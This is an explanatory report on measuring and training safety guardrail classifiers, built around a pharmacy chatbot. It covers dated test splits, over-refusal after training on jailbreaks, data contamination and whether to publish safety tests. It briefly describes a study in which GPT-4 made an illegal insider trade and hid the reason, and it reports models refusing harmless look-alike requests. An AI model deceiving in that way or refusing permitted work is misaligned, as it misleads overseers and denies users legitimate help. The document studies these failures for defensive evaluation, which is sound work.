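The clearest measurements come from research on malicious software. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. They first split the apps at random into ten parts and tested two published classifiers on each part after training them on the other nine. Then they trained the classifiers on the 2014 apps and tested them on those from 2015 and 2016.

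| Classifier | F1, random split | F1, split by date |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 91% | 58% |
| MaMaDroid | 83% | 32% |

Malware comes in families of closely related programs. A random split usually puts at least one member of each family in the training data, which makes the others easier to recognise. A split by date also tests the classifier on families that didn't exist when it was trained.

The drop may be smaller for a pharmacy chatbot, because malware authors work hard to avoid detection and most customers don't. Retraining may not fully solve the problem. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the study, found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

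Pendlebury and colleagues also warn against taking harmful and harmless examples from different periods. If the pharmacy combined violations from a 2023 dataset with allowed requests from its 2026 traffic, a classifier could do well by learning to tell old messages from new ones.

An unrealistic share of violations can also hide the effect of time. If 90% of the apps in a test are malware, a program that flags every app gets an F1 of about 95%. With that share in both training and testing, MaMaDroid's F1 was 97% on the random split and only one point lower on the split by date.

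### Dated splits in content moderation

In *No Time Like the Present*, Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) studied 256,173 comments submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Moderators checked every comment before publication and rejected 16,850. The record therefore has much less selection bias than a set of comments flagged by programs or readers, although moderators can still miss violations.

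Justen and colleagues trained two classifiers on equal amounts of data, one using only comments posted before the test period and the other using comments from the whole 20 months. They then tested both on the same comments, none of which were in the training data.

| Month of test comments | F1, trained on earlier comments | F1, trained on the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 65.5% | 69.3% |
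| January 2020 | 64.1% | 65.1% |
| March 2020 | 52.5% | 64.2% |
| June 2020 | 47.3% | 57.2% |

Over all eight months, the F1 scores were 59.0% and 63.2%, a gap of about four points, but by June the gap was almost ten. The Covid-19 pandemic had filled the comments with words such as "lockdown" that weren't in the first classifier's training data. The second classifier also got worse, so outdated training data doesn't explain the whole decline, although the second classifier declined partly because only a third of its training comments came from the test period.

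Pendlebury and colleagues propose a single measure of performance over time, the area under time:

$$\mathrm{AUT}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{F_k+F_{k+1}}{2}$$

Here $F_k$ is the F1 score in month $k$ and $N$ is the number of months. For the newspaper comments, the formula gives about 57% for the classifier trained on earlier comments and 64% for the other. It is a fair way to compare classifiers over a whole period, but it doesn't show how badly they were doing at the end. A pharmacy choosing a model for July 2020 would have cared much more about the June scores.

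The newspaper classifiers relied on word counts, which makes them especially vulnerable to new vocabulary. Jin and colleagues found that a language model can have the same problem. They trained RoBERTa, a language model, to detect abuse. On English tweets collected over 33 months, its F1 was 83.3% with a random split and 66.3% with a split by date. On tweets covering only ten days, splitting by date lowered F1 only from 88.5% to 88.0%.

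They also tested a larger model that was instructed to identify abuse but not trained on the tweets. On the 33-month collection, it scored 71.5% on the later tweets and 64.3% on the random test set. The later tweets therefore don't seem to have been harder in general, so RoBERTa's score probably dropped because the new tweets differed from its older training data. The size of the drop doesn't depend only on the length of the period, however. On Chinese posts spanning eight years, a similar model lost less than one point, perhaps because the dataset covered only sexism.

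Other kinds of text show the same pattern. *It's about Time* (2023) found that random splits overestimated the performance of every rumour-detection model it tested. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) reports a safety classifier that scored 0.834 on validation data resembling its training data but 0.448 on the final test. The final test differed in more than date, so the drop doesn't show how quickly a classifier goes out of date.

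If the pharmacy buys a guardrail model, the split should fall after the developer's training data ends. Otherwise the model may have learned from data from the test period.

### Accuracy by distance from past violations

Justen and colleagues also divided their comments into four-month periods. The further apart two periods were, the less similar their vocabulary was and the worse a classifier trained on one generally did on the other. This suggests going beyond dates and directly measuring how far each test example is from anything in the record, to see whether performance falls with distance.

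An embedding model, the kind of program that Golchin and Wetter used to find near-duplicates, can supply the distances. For a test example $x$ and the set $V$ of violations recorded before the test period, the distance is

$$d(x)=1-\max_{v\in V}\cos\big(e(x),e(v)\big)$$

where $e(x)$ is the list of numbers that the model produces for $x$ and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. An exact copy of a past violation has a distance of 0. The pharmacy calculates this for every test example, sorts the examples into bands and works out each model's results in each band.

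Here are invented results for two guardrail models on 400 violations and 400 allowed requests:

| Distance | Violations | Caught by A | Caught by B | Allowed requests | Flagged by A | Flagged by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 200 | 196 (98%) | 170 (85%) | 40 | 20 (50%) | 8 (20%) |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 100 | 90 (90%) | 82 (82%) | 80 | 12 (15%) | 10 (13%) |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 60 | 36 (60%) | 48 (80%) | 120 | 6 (5%) | 12 (10%) |
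| Over 0.3 | 40 | 12 (30%) | 30 (75%) | 160 | 2 (1%) | 16 (10%) |
| All | 400 | 334 (83.5%) | 330 (82.5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) | 46 (11.5%) |

Model A looks slightly better overall, but it catches only 30% of the violations least like past ones and flags half of the allowed requests most like past violations. One would expect these errors from a model that judges by resemblance. Model B's results vary much less with distance from past violations. If next year's violations were spread evenly across the four distance bands, A would catch about 70% of them and B about 81%.

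The pharmacy should plot the results for violations and allowed requests separately. Model A's overall accuracy falls only from 90% in the nearest band to 85% in the farthest because the farthest band contains mostly allowed requests, and A does well on those by rarely flagging anything unfamiliar.

Half of the violations in the test are very close to past ones, so the overall score is largely a regression test. If the farthest band were empty, the test would provide almost no evidence about new kinds of violation. The pharmacy shouldn't reject an example because it resembles a past incident, or accept it for that reason alone. It needs examples at every distance from past violations, including nearest-band examples that the policy allows.

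*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a quicker check that compares whole datasets by training a simple classifier to predict whether a prompt came from the training set or the test set. On two halves of the same training set, the classifier's AUROC was 0.503, no better than guessing. If the pharmacy got a similar result when comparing its past violations with those in its test, the test would probably contain little that was new.

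A drop in performance with distance doesn't prove that a model relies on resemblance, because unusual requests may be harder for other reasons. The pharmacy can run the same test on a model that has never trained on its record. If that model's performance drops just as much, the distant examples are probably harder in general. The measure of distance may also miss what matters to the policy, as it would with the six- and nine-tablet questions, so the test is worth repeating with a second embedding model. With only 40 violations in the farthest band, the margin of error on A's 30% is about 14 points.

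The same measurement can provide a warning after launch. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that a classifier's accuracy can fall from 95% to 80% with no error signal until someone supplies correct labels, which may take days or weeks. Distances don't need labels, so the pharmacy can track them every day. A sudden rise in distant messages might mean a new kind of violation, or only that more customers are asking about opening hours. Someone at the pharmacy would have to read a sample to find out.

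## Whether the examples are enough to train on

If the pharmacy's guardrail model misses most violations that look unlike past ones, training it on more examples will help only if it can apply what it learns to cases outside the training set. A training set is adequate if a model trained on it behaves correctly on clauses, contexts and wordings that the set doesn't contain, without refusing or flagging more of what the policy allows.

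Whether the examples are enough to train on depends on more than their number. The pharmacy could turn its 160 dose violations into 16,000 by swapping in other medicines, numbers and ailments, and the model would learn nothing new about privacy or health professionals. It might learn that any question about a number of tablets is a violation. It would then catch every dose violation in a new test, but it would also wrongly flag the customer who asks about six tablets.

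Early results suggested that small training sets could be enough. In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues reported that adding a few hundred safety examples to the training data made chat models based on Meta's LLaMA much safer. They also found that with too many such examples, the models refused harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones. Researchers have since tried this method on models that already refuse most openly harmful requests, and have measured these mistaken refusals more closely.

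### Training a model on its own failures

Gupta and colleagues used the failure rates from their 64 replies per prompt to choose training data. They kept the prompts that sometimes but not always got a harmful reply, 2,388 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 2,488 for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For each prompt, they randomly picked one of the model's own safe replies to train it on. They then trained each model on the hardest half of its prompts.

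For comparison, they trained on a random half, and on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts. They tested the models on new prompts from the same source, WildJailbreak. This public collection contains jailbreaks and harmless prompts written in the same style, with role-play and hypothetical settings.

| Training data | 8B: attack success | 8B: refusal of harmless look-alikes | 3B: attack success | 3B: refusal of harmless look-alikes |
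|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 12.8% | 32.4% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hardest half and harmless look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random half and harmless look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

Training on jailbreaks alone cut attack success to 1–3%, but the models then refused most harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Refusals of such prompts rose from 14–22% to 74–94% across two collections. Refusals of plain harmless prompts also rose, from about 5% to 32–36% for the larger model and 44–55% for the smaller one.

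The likely reason is that every training prompt looked like a jailbreak and every reply was safe, so a model could fit the data by refusing anything written in that style. Training on ordinary harmless prompts raised refusals of look-alikes by at most 10 points, so the jailbreak examples caused most of the increase.

As a remedy, Gupta and colleagues alternated the jailbreaks with an equal number of harmless look-alikes, each paired with a helpful reply from the model. This repaired part of the damage, reducing refusals of look-alikes to 30–51% for the larger model and 52–72% for the smaller one, but attack success rose by 2 to 6 points.

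Attack success is higher after the mixed training than after training on jailbreaks alone, so the mixed training is not strictly better, as Gupta and colleagues describe it. A developer has to decide how many wrong refusals to accept for each harmful reply prevented. After training on the hardest half and the look-alikes, the larger model gives 6.4 fewer harmful replies per 100 jailbreaks than it did before training, and 26.6 more refusals per 100 harmless look-alikes. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the training adds about four wrong refusals for each harmful reply it prevents. If look-alikes are ten times as common as jailbreaks, as they might easily be at a pharmacy, it adds about 40.

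The improvement also carried over unevenly to jailbreaks from another collection, WildGuardMix. For the smaller model, mixed training on the hardest half cut attack success from 6.5% to 1.8%. For the larger model, the same training cut attack success only from 3.2% to 2.9%, and using the random half instead raised it to 4.4%. Testing only on WildJailbreak would have made the training set look much more adequate than it was.

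### Whether the hardest examples teach more

Comparing the hardest half with the random half tests whether difficulty helps, because both halves come from the same pool and each prompt keeps the same safe reply. When Gupta and colleagues trained on jailbreaks alone, the choice of half made almost no difference, since attack success was already close to zero. In the mixed training, the hardest half lowered attack success by a further 2.8 points for the larger model and 3.4 for the smaller one, but it raised refusals of WildJailbreak's harmless look-alikes by 19 and 14 points, respectively.

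Perhaps the hardest examples just make a model more cautious, which a developer could also achieve by mixing in fewer harmless prompts. A fair comparison would vary the share of harmless prompts and compare the two halves at the same refusal rate. Gupta and colleagues tried only equal numbers, but their results allow a rough estimate. If gradually removing harmless prompts from the random-half training lowered the larger model's attack success rate from 7.9% to 3.1% in a straight line as refusals rose from 30.0% to 78.6%, the attack success rate would be about 6.0% at 49% refusals, compared with 5.1% for the hardest half.

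On this estimate, about a third of the 2.8-point advantage remains, and the same calculation gives a similar share for the smaller model. Both shares may be too high, because trade-offs like this usually follow a curve that bends below the straight line.

Random variation in training could also explain part of the difference, because Gupta and colleagues list only one random seed. Attacks on the smaller model succeeded 11.8% of the time at one point in its training on ordinary harmless prompts and 15.7% at another, a larger gap than the one between training on the hardest half of the examples and training on a random half. Both models also belong to the Llama 3 family, and Gupta and colleagues chose the 50% cutoff after looking at how difficulty was distributed. This leaves only weak evidence that hard examples teach more, but there is strong evidence that training on jailbreak examples alone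 causes over-refusal.

### How much a million labels can do

Wu and Wei measured the effect of quantity over a much wider range, from 32 labels to a million. They trained probes for 20 language models from five families. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal features instead of the text itself. The chat model already computes these features, so developers use probes as guardrails that add little computation.

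They defined a probe's error as 1 minus its AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 0. These are the numbers of labels that probes on models from the Qwen2.5 family needed to judge whether a text broke a given clause:

| Size of the model | Labels for an error of 0.20 | For 0.15 | For 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 200,000 | Not reached | Not reached |
| 1.5 billion | 23,000 | 610,000 | Not reached |
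| 7 billion | 2,600 | 11,000 | 220,000 |
| 72 billion | 1,100 | 2,800 | 88,000 |

For the 7-billion model, lowering the error from 0.20 to 0.15 took about four times as many labels, and lowering it from 0.15 to 0.10 took another 20 times as many. No model reached 0.05 with a million labels. Wu and Wei describe the pattern with a formula:

$$E(N,D)=E_N+(0.5-E_N)\,\frac{B}{B+D\sqrt N},\qquad E_N=A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

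$N$ is the model's size in billions of parameters and $D$ is the number of labels. $E_N$ is the floor, the error that would remain however many labels the developer added. For policy violations on Qwen2.5, $A$ is 0.129, $\alpha$ is 0.162 and $B$ is about 2,400, which puts the floor at about 0.09 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.06 for the 72-billion one. The fraction after the brackets is the share of the gap between the error from guessing and the floor that still remains. With about 870 labels, the 7-billion model closes half of that gap.

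The formula is only a rough guide, since its predictions on this task miss the measured errors by about 0.04 on average. Wu and Wei suggest that noisy labels may be the cause. The formula is more useful for deciding whether to collect more labels or use a larger model. In 45 cases where one option clearly had the lower product of model size and number of labels, using formulas fitted to smaller models led to the right choice 73% of the time, compared with 58% for a stopping rule that moved to a larger model once the error stopped falling.

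Wu and Wei changed the number of labels but not their variety, because they drew each smaller training set at random from the same pool. The test on policy violations also used new texts with clauses that were in the training data. Its results therefore show how many labels it takes to apply known clauses to new texts, which is only part of what makes a dataset adequate.

Their test on factual statements comes closer to measuring performance on unfamiliar cases. They trained the probes on some kinds of fact and tested them on others, including who is married to whom. The 7-billion-parameter model reached an error of 0.15 with 16,000 labels, but a million labels were not enough to reach 0.10. Without a matching test on familiar kinds of fact, we can't tell how much of the remaining error comes from unfamiliarity.

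Rapid early improvement can also be misleading. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.90 with only 32 labels on half of the 14 public safety datasets that Wu and Wei compared. Word counts alone could separate many of those labels, so this result is probably better evidence that the datasets are easy than that a model needs little data.

### Five hundred examples or the full set

Sreedhar and colleagues had more encouraging findings about small training sets. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a guardrail model on WildGuardMix, using either the labels alone or labels with written explanations. They gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 the policy categories, the text and the correct label, and asked it to explain the label. They tested the trained models on standard safety datasets and on two collections with custom policies, some of which contradict the usual rules. A policy might allow slurs in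 a game, for example.

| Training | F1, standard tests | F1, custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| Full set, labels only | 83.2% | 84.5% |
| 500 examples with explanations | 82.8% | 86.4% |
| 5,000 examples with explanations | 84.2% | 87.1% |
| Full set with explanations | 84.1% | 87.8% |

Going from 5,000 examples to the full set, about 17 times as many, made no real difference on the standard tests. The 0.7-point gain on custom policies is smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same model.

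The result for 500 examples needs more care to interpret because it comes from a model that went through a single set 50 times. When Sreedhar and colleagues used four random sets of 500 with their usual five passes, the average F1 on the standard tests was 74.6%, below the model's score before training.

Fifty passes over 500 examples and five passes over 5,000 both amount to 25,000 readings. The scores are 82.8% with 500 examples and 84.2% with 5,000, so most of the apparent benefit of having 5,000 examples came from training for longer. The pharmacy should keep the number of readings constant when it compares training sets of different sizes. Otherwise it may pay for thousands of new labels when a few more hours of computing would have worked almost as well.

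Sreedhar and colleagues also added a different kind of data, conversations paired with instructions about which topics an assistant may discuss. This raised F1 on custom policies from 87.1% to 89.3%, about three times the gain from moving to the full set. Similar additions improved two other versions of the model by 1.1 and 2.2 points. Variety may therefore help more than quantity with unfamiliar policies, but the additions also enlarged the training sets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

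### The share of unsafe examples

The rest of the training data also matters. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on seven datasets that differed in size and in their share of unsafe images. They then gave each version 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them written to elicit unsafe images.

| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images | Unsafe output |
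|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

When the training data included the same 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6% of the model's output was unsafe with a dataset of 7.94 million images and 26.2% with a dataset of one million. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the proportion of unsafe images rather than their number.

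Training length complicates this conclusion, as it did with the 500 examples. Every version trained on 25.6 million images in total, counting repeats, so the model with the smaller dataset trained on unsafe images about 2.5 million times and the other about 310,000 times. The experiment shows that the number of different unsafe images matters little, but it can't separate the effect of their proportion from that of how often the model trained on them.

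With every unsafe image removed from its training set, the model still produced 16.6% unsafe output. Some of this came from the text encoder, which converts the prompt into numbers and had already been trained on other data. Replacing it with a version designed for safety lowered the figure to 9.6%. Cleaning one training set doesn't remove what a model's components learned earlier.

The differences appeared only on the prompts written to elicit unsafe images. On the 1,000 ordinary prompts, every version produced unsafe output around 1% of the time. If the pharmacy tested its chatbot only on ordinary questions, it could miss the effects of a bad training set.

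These results apply only loosely to guardrail models, because a guardrail model learns to flag the violations in its training set rather than imitate them as an image generator does. For the pharmacy's chat model, the closer parallel to an unsafe training image is a training conversation in which the assistant gives forbidden advice.

### Leaving out a whole clause

The pharmacy can test adequacy directly by leaving one clause of its policy, such as privacy, out of the training examples. It trains the model only on examples about doses and prescriptions, then tests it on new examples from all three clauses. The results for doses and prescriptions show how well the model handles familiar clauses, and the results for privacy show whether it can apply a clause it never trained on.

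The pharmacy has to remove every request that involves privacy from the training set, including allowed requests and those that also involve another clause. It also has to give the model the text of the privacy clause during the test, because the model can't apply a rule it doesn't have. A traditional classifier can't take that text as input, so for that kind of model the pharmacy should leave out a context instead, such as every request from a parent or carer.

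Training on progressively larger sets produces a learning curve, which plots performance against the number of examples. The pharmacy should draw separate curves for familiar and unfamiliar clauses. Here are invented results, with 200 violations and 200 allowed requests in each test:

| Training examples | Familiar violations caught | Familiar allowed requests flagged | Privacy violations caught | Privacy allowed requests flagged |
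|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| 250 | 75% | 8% | 66% | 10% |
| 500 | 84% | 6% | 68% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 5% | 68% | 13% |
| 2,000 | 94% | 4% | 68% | 16% |

The row for zero examples is essential because it shows what share of privacy violations the model catches from its earlier training alone. The pharmacy's examples raised that share by only eight points. Beyond 500 examples, the share stays flat while over-refusal on privacy grows, so the extra examples make the model worse on this unfamiliar clause. An average over all three clauses would hide this decline behind the gains on doses and prescriptions.

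A flat curve on unfamiliar cases means more examples of the same kind are unlikely to improve performance on those cases. If the curve is flat near 100%, the training set may be adequate for that clause, provided that over-refusal hasn't risen. If it is flat at 68%, the set is inadequate, but the curve alone doesn't show why.

The pharmacy can find the cause by changing one thing at a time. If a larger model trained on the same examples does much better, the original model was limiting performance, which would fit the floors in Wu and Wei's formula. If experts review the privacy test and find many wrong labels, the true performance may be higher than 68%. The pharmacy can test variety by comparing a model trained on 500 examples about doses with one trained on 250 about doses and 250 about prescriptions. If the model trained on the mixed set does better on privacy, the pharmacy should look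 for new kinds of example, perhaps from other clauses or other companies' policies.

With 200 violations, the margin of error on 68% is about 6.5 points, so the curve could look flat despite a small improvement. The result for privacy may not hold for the other clauses, so the pharmacy should repeat the test with each clause left out in turn. Even then it would have only three results, too few to predict how the model would handle a fourth clause.

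A larger policy collection would give better evidence. Wu and Wei's dataset contains 46 clauses from three sets of categories, enough to leave many out of training in turn. Some clauses overlap, so leaving out animal abuse, for example, would mean removing it from two of the sets. The best model that Song and colleagues trained had an F1 20 points lower on policies absent from its training, which gives some idea of how large the drop can be.

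### More examples or the written policy

If the privacy curve is flat, the pharmacy can either collect privacy examples or train a model to work from the written policy. Sreedhar and colleagues' results favour the written policy when the rules are unfamiliar. WildGuard, a guardrail model trained on WildGuardMix, and a Llama model trained on the same data with labels only both scored 83.2% on the standard tests. On custom policies, WildGuard scored 68.8% and the Llama model 84.5%.

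Sreedhar and colleagues attribute WildGuard's weakness to its input format, which doesn't include the policy. Part of the gap may instead come from the underlying model, since WildGuard is based on a Mistral model and even the Llama model without further training scored 78.8%. Still, training on a large set of labelled examples didn't prepare WildGuard for rules that weren't in its input.

A model given the policy may not learn to apply it. On the custom-policy collection that departs most from ordinary safety rules, training on labels alone barely changed the Llama model's F1, which went from 82.2% to 81.8%. Training on the full set with explanations raised it to 88.2%. The pharmacy's experts could therefore write down which words of a clause decide each case, which would also help them notice cases the policy doesn't settle.

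More examples still help more than extra clauses when the rule is stable and the hard part is how people talk, since no clause can list all the ways a customer might hint at taking too many tablets. But examples can't replace a decision about what the rule means. If the pharmacy hasn't decided whether "label" includes the pharmacist's sticker, a thousand more questions about prescribed doses will only teach the model the annotators' guesses.

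Models that explain their reasoning are also slower. In Sreedhar and colleagues' tests, full explanations increased the average time per request by 171%, from 0.019 seconds to about 0.05. Limiting the explanation to one sentence reduced the increase to 35% but lowered F1 on custom policies to 85.4%. For a pharmacy that answers a few thousand customers a day, an extra 0.03 seconds per request hardly matters.

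## Whether safety evaluation data should be published

Suppose the pharmacy advertises that its chatbot replied safely to 98% of 1,000 test requests. A patients' group can't examine the test from that figure alone. If the pharmacy also publishes the requests, labels, policy and replies, the group can ask its own pharmacist to relabel 100 of the requests. It can also count how many requests concern privacy, see how well a word list classifies them, and put the same requests to a rival's chatbot.

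Because some evaluation data is unpublished, outsiders can't tell how much the strict scoring rule contributes to the low scores on OpenAI's internal set, or how many of the prompts that Young withheld have doubtful labels.

Public data also lets people compare products fairly. Artificial Analysis gave the same 7,232 requests from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest to specialist guardrail models, OpenAI's moderation service and two general-purpose models. It published the instructions it used for each, so anyone who doubts the ranking can repeat the test. Being able to repeat it is valuable here because Artificial Analysis partnered with NVIDIA, whose own guardrail models are in the comparison.

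Public datasets may look worse than private ones simply because people can examine them. Golchin and Wetter could count the near-duplicates in AdvBench because it is free to download. A private dataset may contain just as many without anyone outside knowing.

### Two audits of capability tests

The best evidence that datasets need auditing comes from tests of ability rather than safety. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in 2024. Each problem describes a fault in a real program, and automatic tests check the model's repair. Each problem was reviewed by three software engineers before release.

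OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct repair doesn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the problem description never mentioned. For example, one problem's tests reject any repair that doesn't create a function called "get_annotation", although the description doesn't give that name.

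The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, where flaws are likely to be more common. It still amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so the test had almost no room left to measure real improvement.

The second audit concerned FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI keeps nearly all private. Epoch's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) cites an original estimate that 7% of the problems were faulty and reports known, uncorrected errors in only 2%. By May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third, according to a notice on Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page. By June, Epoch had corrected 135 problems and deleted 12, together 42% of the original 350, according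 to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

Both audits are strong evidence that expert-written datasets can contain many errors. They are weaker evidence that publication leads people to find those errors, because both came from the organisations that made the tests. SWE-bench Verified had been public for a year and a half before OpenAI announced the results of its audit.

Publication made the audit easier to check, since any programmer can open the tests and confirm that the name "get_annotation" is missing from the description. Readers of Epoch's correction, by contrast, have to trust Epoch's account of what was wrong with the private problems. OpenAI still concluded that the field needs more privately written tests, because it also found in its audit that models had memorized some of the answers.

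### Contamination by copies and close variants

To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem in SWE-bench Verified, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID.

GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. Those 31 account for 6.2 points of its score, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. In at least one case, the model's written reasoning included details from the program's later release notes, though OpenAI doesn't claim that memory explains all 31.

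Developers can find exact copies by searching the training data for matching strings, but close variants are harder to find. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", texts that pose the same task as a test problem in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a collection of basic programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder collection. They also reproduced the filters that several AI companies have described, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

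They then measured how such duplicates affect a score. They split 250 reasoning problems from a test called MuSR into two halves and wrote four variants of each problem in one half. They replaced 500 of the 10,000 examples in a training set with these variants, then tested the trained models on the other half, which had no variants in the training set. In three different models, accuracy was 10 to 11 points higher than after training without the variants. Two of the three models may already have been trained on the MuSR problems, but that would have affected the runs with and without the variants alike.

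Three things weaken this result. For Olmo 3, part of the 11-point gap arose because the model without the variants got worse late in training, from 57.4% to 51.0%. The share of variants is also debatable, because Spiesberger and colleagues estimated it from MBPP, whose simple exercises are common online, and they had found no natural variants of MuSR in the data they searched. Safety examples may also behave differently from the reasoning and programming problems they tested.

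If safety examples do behave the same way, withholding a test won't fully protect it, and will protect ordinary examples much less than unusual ones. Programmers write exercises like those in MBPP without having seen MBPP. Similarly, "Can I take more than it says on the box?" must appear on hundreds of health forums, so a chatbot will have trained on variants of the pharmacy's private examples even if the pharmacy never publishes them.

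The evidence on guardrail models is more dramatic but weaker. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) tested protectai-v2, a prompt-injection detector, on two sets of prompts. The detector had an F1 of 1.000 on 50 machine-written prompts that overlap with public data, and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JBB-Behaviors that they describe as unseen. They take this as evidence that the detector had memorized public examples.

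However, the two sets also differ in content. The first contains prompt injections and jailbreaks, which the detector is meant to catch, while JBB-Behaviors contains plain harmful requests and harmless counterparts. A detector that flags attempts to override instructions could miss every harmful request even if it had memorized nothing.

The F1 score of zero is also doubtful. Neves and colleagues present it as the best F1 over a range of cutoffs, but half of the 200 prompts are harmful, so a cutoff low enough to flag everything would give an F1 of 0.667. Their own product scored 0.714, only slightly better than flagging everything, and it flagged 53% of the harmless prompts. To isolate the effect of contamination, they would need new prompts of the same kind as the old ones.

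### A published insider-trading prompt

Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* reports that publishing a safety test may have made models fail it more often, whereas contamination normally raises scores. The test is a single prompt, first published in November 2023, that gives a model the chance to trade illegally on inside information. In the original study, GPT-4 often made the trade and then hid the reason.

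Aithos, a foundation that studies how reliably AI systems make decisions, wrote 200 variants of the original prompt that kept its meaning. Fifty were much shorter, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. It ran each prompt 100 times on each model and counted how often the model made the trade.

| Model | Much shorter variants | Published prompt | Much longer variants |
|---|---|---|---|
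| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 | About 0% | About 31% | Very low |
| Llama 3.3 | About 1% | Over 85% | Inconsistent account |

Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 were trained after the prompt came out, and Aithos suggests that seeing it may have given them a narrow blind spot. This is possible because articles about the prompt describe GPT-4 making the trade, and a model trained on them might have learned to continue the story the same way.

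But several older models also failed most often on the published prompt and on variants of similar length. The prompt should not have been in the training data of one of them, Claude Haiku 3. Aithos acknowledges that the original's wording and length may be especially effective at producing the illegal trade. That would not be surprising, because researchers publish prompts that work. If someone picks an unusually effective prompt and rewrites it 200 times, most of the rewrites will probably be less effective, whether or not any model was trained on the original.

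The short variants may also leave out details that make the trade tempting, even if the basic situation is the same. The study gives conflicting results for the much longer variants. One passage puts Llama 3.3's violation rate near zero, while another describes high and variable rates. If the second passage is right, the model's failures extend well beyond the published wording.

The 100 runs give a precise result for this prompt but are little evidence about published prompts in general. A convincing test would be to train two copies of a model, one on the full data and one with the prompt and everything written about it removed. A cheaper test would be to compare how newer models do on 50 published prompts and 50 equally effective prompts that their writers had kept private.

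The study is still a good reason not to rely on one famous prompt, because Llama 3.3 nearly always makes the trade when given the original and almost never does when given the short variants.

### Harmful detail

The other argument against publication is that a safety dataset could help people cause harm. The risk depends on which part of the dataset the builder publishes. A reader learns nothing from the question about nine tablets. A jailbreak that works on current chatbots is more dangerous, because anyone can copy it and attach their own request. The replies are often the most dangerous part, since a harmful reply may contain the instructions that the policy forbids.

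The pharmacy could therefore publish its requests and labels but withhold working jailbreaks and harmful replies. Readers could then check the labels and coverage, but not the automatic judge's verdicts on the withheld replies. Real customers' messages also raise privacy concerns, which the pharmacy could avoid by publishing rewritten versions.

In chemistry, even the questions may be sensitive. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about procedures with both good and bad uses. The company Scale AI built it with a US government centre and announced it in October 2026. Scale reports that models generally answer about 50% of the questions correctly and that the best answer about 67%. A Scale executive told FedScoop that the company withholds the data so that no model has seen it, which is a concern about contamination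 more than misuse.

Scale also reports that models often differ from experts about how serious a question's risk is. Reasonable chemists could disagree with some of the experts' judgements, but other chemists cannot check how often they would because the questions are withheld.

### Arrangements between publishing and secrecy

A builder who publishes a dataset can mark every file with a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. If a model can later complete the string from its first few characters, at least one marked document got into its training data.

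OpenAI recommends strict filtering for marker strings and password protection for posted datasets. Filtering works only if developers choose to do it, and it fails when someone copies or rewords the examples without including the string. The insider-trading dataset carried a marker string, but articles that quote the prompt may omit it. A model's failure to complete the string doesn't prove that its training data excluded the examples.

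Another option is to publish practice prompts and keep the official test hidden. AILuminate, a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 hidden ones in each language, covering 12 kinds of hazard. MLCommons released a tenth of the practice set under an open licence and gives access to the rest on request. Developers can test their own systems on the practice set, and MLCommons runs the official test.

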